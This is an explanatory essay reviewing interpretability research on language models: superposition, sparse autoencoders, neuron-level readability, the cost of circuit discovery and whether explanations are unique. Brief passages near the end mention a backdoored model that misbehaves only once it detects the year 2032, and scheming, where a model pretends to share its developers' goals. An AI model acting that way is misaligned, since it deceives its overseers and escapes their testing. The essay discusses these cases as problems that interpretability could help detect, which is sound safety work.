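In the pentagon, the first three steps of the argument are true and the fourth is false. The first of the two stored numbers responds to all five features and the second to four of them, so neither has a stable meaning. But anyone who knows the five directions can tell from the pair which feature is present. If the numbers are 0.31 and 0.95, for example, it is feature 2. Superposition describes how a network encodes its features, so the conclusion that nobody can understand the network requires the further premise that nobody can find the directions.

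Astronomers face a related difficulty with sunlight, in which the spectral lines of many elements overlap. Kirchhoff could separate them because he had first recorded each element's lines in a flame. Researchers have no such catalogue for a language model, so they have to infer from its activations which features it has, how many there are, and in which directions they lie. If a network had packed unrelated features together only because they rarely interfere, many other packings would have worked almost as well, and a neuron's particular mixture would be little help in identifying them. This serious practical difficulty led researchers to look for tools.

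### Learning the list of features

The most popular tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. If h is the original list of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here f has many more entries than h, one for each feature on the list, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

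|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the strength of that penalty. If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, a list that reconstructs each activation from only a few entries has a fair chance of being the right one.

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic extracted features from a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. A rater scored how well the neurons and features could be explained, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. Some features represented DNA sequences, Hebrew text or legal language. A year later the company extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and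 when researchers increased its activation, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

This was good evidence that people could read at least part of the code. But the reconstruction always leaves something out. One can measure how much by replacing h with ĥ and running the rest of the model. The usual measure is the *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in five has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6.

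Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thought the published losses made the damage from autoencoders look small. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last reductions in loss take far more training than the first. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), he estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a model predict no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which can make the loss worse still. Leo Gao, who had worked on autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed, but also wanted to judge them by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda thought they could be useful despite poor reconstruction, and cautioned that converting losses to computing power is hard to do well.

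The damage matters because an explanation of the reconstruction doesn't cover what the autoencoder leaves out, which could include the behaviour a researcher was looking for. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that autoencoders can also produce plausible features for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

### Back to the neurons

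By 2026 some researchers doubted that they needed a learned list of features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of language models and found that the neurons describe the computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined the features learned by 13 transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of an MLP block from its input. Many of these features essentially duplicated single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the later layers, the duplicates often made up more than half of all feature activity. They also tended to reappear when researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. The other features varied more, and a feature that depends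 on the random start is less likely to be something the model itself uses.

The strongest challenge came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that he and his colleagues had misread the original evidence for superposition.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his new explanation that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, which people had failed to identify.

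In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a famous circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of those neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print.

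He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural methods that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training images the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer made sense to him, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version did. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which the larger versions divided among several neurons. The small versions did not have the most confusing neurons, which they should have had if lack of space forces networks to pack unrelated things together.

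This is good evidence that superposition did not cause the tangle in InceptionV1, but it is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts images into about a thousand categories, and its last layer has 1,024 units, so the full-size network was hardly short of units there. A language model has to deal with almost anything people write about.

### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

For language models, Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its neurons differ from the simple ReLU neuron. Each one computes two sums from the running state, a gate g and a value u, and multiplies them:

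a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is similar to ReLU but smoother. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If g is 3, then SiLU(g) is about 2.9, so a value of 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and a value of −2 gives −5.7. If g is −3, then SiLU(g) is −0.14 and the activation is close to zero for either value. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata calls these the neuron's two *poles*. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

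He thinks many of the apparent mixtures come from neurons that branch out during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a random mixture. Tools can also make a neuron look like a mixture. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the software looked only at the preceding words, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

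The 90 per cent figure and the 1.7 per cent from 2023 come from studies that used different models, tools and standards, so they do not show that neurons have become fifty times as readable. Counting poles separately also means that a neuron with two unrelated poles can count as two clean ones. Cammarata calls his audits preliminary and says that the 90 per cent depends on what counts as a single job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

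*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, tested this more rigorously on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. The model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word).

They first tested whether weak activations matter. For each run of the model, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Bushnaq's warning that a small percentage can represent a lot of training applies here too. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of the computing used in training. On that estimate, a 2.9 per cent rise is like training with a little over half the computing, which is a real setback but far smaller than the one Bushnaq described.

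Then they tested whether short descriptions capture what the neurons do. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to predict when the neuron would fire:

- It could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- It could estimate strong activations word by word. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and putting the estimates in its place repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the test could have repaired.
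- It could write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

The first test is fairly easy, because a description such as "about the *Titanic*" would separate the right passages from random ones even if the neuron responded to all shipwrecks. The other two are harder to pass with a vague description, and the last one uses text that nobody had collected in advance. Tigges and colleagues still found some truly polysemantic neurons, including one that responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

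### What a neuron contributes

A neuron with a single purpose can seem to have several unrelated ones if one studies only what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron fires in passages about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in passages about the New Testament, which includes the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

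A neuron can respond to many things, but it always adds the same list of numbers to the running state, multiplied by its activation, so its contribution can vary only in size and sign. That list could still mix several concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

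Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable even though it was spread over many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then used neurons for practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

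### Objections

Several researchers thought Cammarata had claimed too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how top models work. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

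Potts's complaint about a hunch has been weaker since November, when Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published their tests. His second complaint still stands. Having a dictionary for a language is far from understanding everything written in it, and we can't yet use labels for neurons to explain how thousands of them together produce an answer.

The choice of thresholds is a more specific problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features if they looked only at the strongest activations. When they sampled from the whole range, the neurons did noticeably worse. They also looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. The best learned feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself for 75.6 per cent of the phrases, while the figure for the best single neuron was close to zero.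 Two-word phrases are numerous and individually rare, and according to the theory of superposition, such features do not get their own neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for the best neuron was 20.1 per cent.

The sparsity result also depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. Mixture-of-experts models often have one expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that including this expert raises the share of active neurons kept by the Tigges rule from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 per cent holds the loss to the same level. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which groups similar tokens before they reach the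 neurons. Nobody has run that check on the model Goodfire tested. inneratom-ai also tested 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another worry, about which texts researchers test. It argues that people want to understand models mainly to foresee surprising behaviour, so descriptions of models should hold up on surprising inputs. It suggests testing them on inputs such as gibberish, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This demand is fair, because a description based on ordinary text could be accurate nearly everywhere and still fail on the inputs that matter most for safety.

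### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests both sides may be partly right. She believes well-trained models near full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream (the running state that all layers share) but not in the neurons.

Superposition is certainly more necessary in the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions. Each of the model's 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, so 458,752 neurons add to the same 4,096 numbers, or 112 for every dimension. Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, their directions could not all be at right angles. Unless most of those meanings are repeats or combinations of one another, the stream has to hold more features than it has dimensions.

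Linsefors's other main reason is noise. Small overlaps add up when many features are present, and she expects the errors to become too large if the neurons use superposition as the stream does. A network could correct them, but she thinks the drawbacks of doing so would probably outweigh the benefits. She also cites a method from Goodfire for dividing a network's weights into simple working parts. It found fewer parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, but one would expect more if the neurons used superposition.

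The toy model from 2022 shows how neurons that each respond to one feature can exist alongside a stream where features overlap. The model stores five features in two numbers, so the features overlap there, as they do in the stream. Each of its five outputs passes through a bias and a ReLU, as a neuron does, and responds to a single feature as long as few features are present at once. Whether the model looks tangled therefore depends on whether someone examines the stored numbers or the outputs.

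If Linsefors is right, then for the same reason, overlapping directions in real models do not imply that the neurons are meaningless. Researchers could then interpret much of what the MLP blocks do without first training an autoencoder. The attention modules would still be a problem, because they read directly from the residual stream and have no MLP neurons to separate the features first.

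## Scale: the argument that there is too much to explain

Even if every neuron in a language model had one clear meaning, somebody would still have to identify those meanings and work out how the neurons combine. People who doubt that this is possible worry that a model has too many parts to examine, that it contains too many facts and exceptions for any short account to be accurate, or that the right account would take too long to find.

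### A minute per neuron

Qwen3-32B, the open model that Cammarata examined, has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons in each:

64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons

At one minute per neuron, reading them all would take about 27,300 hours. That is 15 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year, or one year for a team of fifteen. But each neuron can also influence those in later layers, and the number of such pairs is

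25,600² × (64 × 63)/2 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹²

A minute for each pair would take 12 million person-years.

People do not need to examine most pairs of neurons. One neuron's direct effect on another depends on how well the numbers the first adds to the running state match the second's input weights. A single graphics processor could calculate this match for every pair in a few minutes, and people could then examine the strongest matches. This calculation misses effects that pass through attention modules or other neurons.

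AI agents can also do much of the analysis. They wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and Cammarata's essay recommends running experiments on networks "at agentic scale". A thousand agents working in parallel, at one minute per neuron, could examine every neuron in Qwen3-32B in 27 hours. Examining every pair of neurons at the same rate would take them about 2,500 years, so they too would have to choose which pairs to examine.

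At 20 words per neuron, the descriptions would run to 33 million words, or more than a year of full-time reading. Few people would need to read them all, as with an encyclopedia, but readers would need to trust the entries they looked up. The agents that write the descriptions are themselves networks that nobody fully understands, but researchers can check a description without trusting its author, as Tigges and colleagues did. For explanations of a model's behaviour, testingthewaters suggests asking whether they help us predict what the model will do better than we could from the prompt alone.

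Counting a model's neurons also says little about how many of them matter at any one moment. In its November 2026 test of 23 models, inneratom-ai counted the neurons a model must keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The results for ordinary models, which have no separate experts, were:

| Family | Smallest model (weights) | Neurons per token | Largest model (weights) | Neurons per token |
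|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 14,000 | 27 billion | 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 31,000 | 14 billion | 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion | 45,000 | 7 billion | 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion | 121,000 | 8 billion | 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number rose twentyfold. A person who spent a minute on each of the 286,000 neurons needed for one token in the largest model would take more than two and a half years of full-time work, but could reuse the descriptions for the next token. The test also selected neurons because they were active, whether or not they affected the prediction, so a better selection method might keep far fewer. Model size isn't the only influence on the number, since the smallest Granite model needs more neurons than the largest OLMo.

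The number of neurons is therefore a weak reason to say that neural networks can never be understood. Reading a network with so many neurons takes a lot of work, but people have to do less of it as AI agents take over.

### Facts that no rule can replace

Having more people study a model would not help if nobody could condense their findings. Hendrycks and Hiscott made this argument in AI Frontiers. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation that a person can hold in mind has to fit in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were accurate, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model instead. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

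Counting supports part of this argument. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so it can hold at most 2^8,000 different descriptions, while a terabyte file can have 2^(8 trillion) different contents. So almost no terabyte file can be recovered from a kilobyte description.

The size of a model's file exaggerates how much there is to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers. A better measure is how much knowledge a model stores. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. For Qwen3-32B, which has about 33 billion weights, that is up to about 66 billion bits, or 8 gigabytes. Nobody can derive facts such as the capital of Burkina Faso from general principles, so a complete account of the model's knowledge might be gigabytes long.

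The explanation of how a system uses its information can still be short. Biologists can explain how DNA specifies proteins with a table of 64 words, although the table doesn't shorten the roundworm's genome of 100 million letters. Researchers might likewise explain how a model looks up a capital city without listing every capital it knows. Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is also too strict. No doctor could explain the human body in a kilobyte, but doctors manage by learning the main principles and looking up the rest.

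Hendrycks and Hiscott are more persuasive about exceptions. They argue that much of a model's complexity deals with cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that a summary leaves these cases out. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and found a clear pattern, but it disappeared when they used a different set of texts. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task. The components they identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Researchers can add an exception to their account once they find it, but a summary that fits ordinary text does little to help them find it.

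### The search for small circuits

Even if a short, accurate account exists, finding it might take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons. Among other things, they asked whether a network contains a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a given input when all the other neurons are switched off. They call such a set a sufficient circuit.

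A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but a network with as many neurons as Qwen3-32B has about 8 × 10⁶⁵ sets of twelve neurons to try. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding small circuits is NP-hard, like finding the best fold for a chain on a grid. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as computer scientists believe, then no method can quickly find small circuits in every network. Under similar assumptions, the problem remains hard even in networks with only a few layers, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

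Finding a circuit that matches the network on *every* input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may require a huge search. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look accurate on test examples but fail on others.

They also found questions that a computer can answer quickly. It can find neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample just by running the network on the examples. It can also quickly find a circuit that is sufficient to produce the right output, along with one neuron that the circuit needs. If the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, then removing neurons one at a time, in any order, must at some point change the output from right to wrong. A computer can find such a point among 1.6 million neurons in 21 runs by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining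 range. The neurons left just before that point form the circuit, though many of them may do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method gets interesting results because it is good at this easier task.

Adolfi and colleagues' hardness proofs concern the worst case, which includes networks wired to encode a difficult puzzle. Trained networks might be easier, as natural proteins are, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. They also leave open how hard the search is if a circuit only has to approximate the network's output, which is usually all researchers ask for.

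Hardness results also depend on assumptions that can turn out to be false. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard ones with a proof that originally came from an Anthropic model. One was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow essentially as the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, which saves about 1 per cent of the time for a million numbers, ignoring overheads. Adolfi and colleagues did not rely on either assumption, and the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution still stands.

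Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, so it does not directly apply to a single pass through a fixed network, which always ends after a fixed number of steps. A model also has a limited vocabulary and a maximum text length, so a computer could in principle answer any question about its outputs by trying every possible text. This is infeasible in practice, since Qwen3's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹⁸ texts of 100 tokens. A chatbot that runs repeated passes and stores notes in an unlimited external memory is more like a general program, and Rice's theorem could apply to such systems as a class.

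### Is running the network the best we can do?

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues, much as Dean Ball does, that an advanced AI acting in the world will plausibly be computationally irreducible, so the best way to predict it is generally to run it. Nobody has proved this about neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is working on roughly the opposite conjecture, which Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) call the *matching sampling principle* in *Competing with sampling*. Under this principle, given suitable advice about a network's structure, some method can estimate the network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs for the same computing time.

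Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks for testing such methods. One has just ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₁ and then x₂, and has to say which is the second largest, meaning the smaller one. The researchers built a perfect version by hand, whose two neurons end with the activations

a = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If a is positive, x₂ is larger and the network chooses x₁. If b is positive, it chooses x₂. For the numbers 3 and 1, a is 0 and b is 2, so it correctly chooses the 1. The trained network does nearly the same with slightly uneven weights. From those weights, the researchers calculated that it should make one mistake in about 13,000 pairs, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate that precisely by running the network would take tens of thousands of trials.

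ARC's researchers also more or less understand a network with 32 weights. The next one they studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second largest of ten numbers 95.3 per cent of the time. They worked out what five of its sixteen neurons do. Some of these track the largest number so far, leaving one out. Most of the other eleven are more densely connected, and nobody at ARC could turn the partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Such an estimate is hard to make as precise as one from running the network, since 10,000 random trials give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

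In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) presents these estimates as an intermediate target on the way to completely understanding a leading model. If the standard is complete understanding, it is easy to see why he thinks people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how such models work.

### How much researchers can explain

Researchers can explain more when they set a narrower goal, such as explaining how a model answers a single prompt. In 2025 Anthropic traced circuits in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. Even the successful explanations covered only a small part of the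 computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyze. The researchers also chose the prompts, so success on a quarter of them does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model.

Another approach is to build models that are easier to explain. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the matching quotation mark, were about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. But the researchers had trouble keeping the models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

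*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead limited how many neurons could be active at a time, to 8 of the 8,192 in each layer. Its five-layer model was trained on simple children's stories. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98 per cent, and eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95 per cent of that probability. Some of the eleven respond to a character being hungry, and reversing one of these made "eat" much less likely. For 14 of 15 other examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons met the same standard, and the median was 12. A model can therefore write simple English in a way that people can follow in detail. But this model had learned very little, so it is weak evidence about models trained on much of the internet.

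### Laws that leave out the neurons

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that neural networks are hard to understand mainly because their numbers, though all visible, interact in complicated ways. Physicists faced a similar problem with gases and found laws for pressure and temperature without following each molecule. The paper proposes a similar "learning mechanics" that would describe broad features of training and leave out most details, because a theory as detailed as the thing it describes would be useless.

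Korznikov and colleagues found a law of this kind when they trained 35 models with different limits. Let M be the number of neurons in a layer divided by the length of the running state, and K the number that can be active at once. The loss is roughly

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

For the model that learned about hungry Jack, M is 32 and K is 8:

L = 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969 ≈ 1.44

The measured loss was 1.47. The formula was fitted to results that included this one, so the match is not a prediction, but the formula describes the models well without including any information about what individual neurons do.

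Another law concerns the size of the steps in training. Imagine the loss as a valley with curvature s, and let x be the distance from the bottom. Each step moves x downhill by the slope, sx, times a step size η:

new x = x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so training overshoots the bottom but gets closer to it. With a curvature of 250, it multiplies x by −1.5 and gets further away. The change comes at s = 2/η, which is 200 here. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when each step uses all the training data, the curvature of many different networks rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, rather than staying well below this limit or rising past it until training fails.

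Laws like these show that people can explain some things about a large network without reading its neurons. But the laws describe averages, so a model's loss could follow the expected curve exactly even if the model had one dangerous behavior.

### When one hidden behaviour matters

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests could easily miss this. Even for failures that can occur at any time, a million tests without a failure give only 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about three in a million. A model that gives a billion answers a day could still fail about 3,000 times in that day.

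Knowing how a model works could reveal failures too rare to appear in testing. Suppose a harmful action requires two independent conditions, each of which occurs in one input in 100,000. Researchers could measure each rate with a few million tests and multiply the rates to get one in ten billion, without ever seeing the action. They would need an explanation of the model to know that these are the right conditions and that nothing else triggers the action. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a more ambitious version. ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

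An explanation that accounts for nearly all of a model's performance might still miss what matters. Bushnaq points out that if a sparse autoencoder captured half of a model's features, or even a tenth, the loss might rise by only a small fraction of a unit. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses a related difficulty with *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. An explanation would have to cover scheming, which contributes nothing to the model's ordinary performance, without also covering countless other details that contribute nothing.

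How complete an explanation has to be therefore depends on what people want to use it for. One well-tested circuit can show that a model has a dangerous behaviour, but showing that it has none requires an account of everything that could produce one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may well demonstrate that a model has bad goals, "but failure to do so tells us little". Ruling out one specific behaviour would take less work. To show that a model never acts on the date, for instance, researchers would have to trace every route by which information about the date can reach its output, but no others.

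### Ambitious and pragmatic research

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks specific safety problems where looking inside a model might help, and judges its methods by experiment. Earlier that year, the company's researchers had found that sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

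Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to give up on finding complete mechanisms, but they favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using such patterns to make models more honest and harder to manipulate. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", and they reply that a real MRI scanner shows which regions of a brain are active without tracing thoughts nerve cell by nerve cell.

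*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding. It cites the work on sparse weights as progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls its programme "an ambitious bet". ARC wants methods that a computer could apply to any network, and accepts that people may not be able to read the results.

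The two approaches can start from the same problem. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A pragmatic researcher might look for a signal inside the model that shows when the training will carry over to a new situation, and would be satisfied if the signal proved reliable in tests. An ambitious researcher would also want to know what the training changed in the network and why the change applied only in some contexts.

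## Whether there is one explanation, and whether people could follow it

Even if researchers had described every neuron in a network and traced every circuit, a sceptic could object that a different account fits the evidence equally well, or that the right account is too hard for people to understand.

### Two ways to compute the same thing

Take the task of telling whether exactly one of two statements, a and b, is true. One procedure checks that at least one is true and then excludes the case where both are: (a or b) and not (a and b). Another looks for either of the two acceptable cases: (a and not b) or (b and not a). With 1 for true and 0 for false, the steps are:

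| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures always give the right answer, so nobody could tell from a network's answers which one it uses. This case lacks *identifiability*, the property that the available evidence singles out one of the candidate explanations.

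Looking inside the network provides more evidence. Here is a network that does the task with two neurons, P and Q:

P = ReLU(2 − a − b)

Q = ReLU(3 − 2a − 2b)

output = 3P − 2Q

If a and b are both false, P is 2, Q is 3 and the output is 0. If exactly one is true, P, Q and the output are all 1. If both are true, all three are 0. Each neuron has the same value whether only a or only b is true, so the network never computes "a and not b", and we can reject the second procedure.

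We can still read the neurons in two ways. P may stand for "not both true", since it is above 0.5 in exactly those cases, and Q for "both false", since it is above 2 only then. Or P may stand for "both false", with a threshold of 1.5, and Q for "not both true", with a threshold of 0.5. Either reading fits all four inputs.

An experiment can decide whether P stands for "not both true" or "both false". We give the network an input where only a is true, but overwrite P with 2, the value it has when both statements are false. The answer should still be yes if P stands for "not both true", which holds in both cases, but should become no if P stands for "both false". The output is (3 × 2) − (2 × 1) = 4, which is a yes if we count anything above 0.5 as a yes. P therefore stands for "not both true", and every other swap of this kind supports the same conclusion.

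### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A trained network can have many explanations that pass the field's usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on this task and counted such explanations. One network, with two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output, contained 85 circuits that each gave the right answers alone. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps in about 536 ways.

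The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures for the task and looking for neurons that could be carrying out each step. This test was stricter, because swaps like the one above had to have the predicted effect every time. Both procedures passed, with 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring the simplest explanation did not reduce the options to one. Networks that learned up to four tasks at once had fewer explanations, as one would expect if they had less spare capacity.

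These totals exaggerate how many different explanations there are. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another network of the same size. Many differ only in what a neuron would do in situations that never arise. If we count readings as the same when they assign every neuron the same truth value on every input, only six remain, and three of those are the other three with two neurons' roles swapped.

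The researchers also tried 56 formulas for the task in that network, and only four passed the swapping test. All four are variations on "(a or b) and not both". The interventions therefore settled the basic procedure but not which neurons carry out which step, because the four formulas could be matched to neurons in twelve ways in total.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many small regions that a few passed by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux and colleagues collect similar results for neural networks with random weights. Maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered for a decision can look just as sensible after someone scrambles the weights. Sparse autoencoders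 and searches for circuits or matching procedures can also succeed on random networks.

*Probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations, can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Meloux and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations of the language model BERT whether a film review was positive. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did so well that no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from them. Reviews contain words such as "awful", and random weights preserve enough of the difference between words for a probe to use. The probes' success is therefore no evidence that BERT itself computes whether a review is positive.

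The remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks and see how often they do as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high)/(1 + number of random networks tested)

If 3 random networks out of 100 match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches, since 1/21 is about 0.048. Some findings pass this test. For example, BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies when the probes looked for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs.

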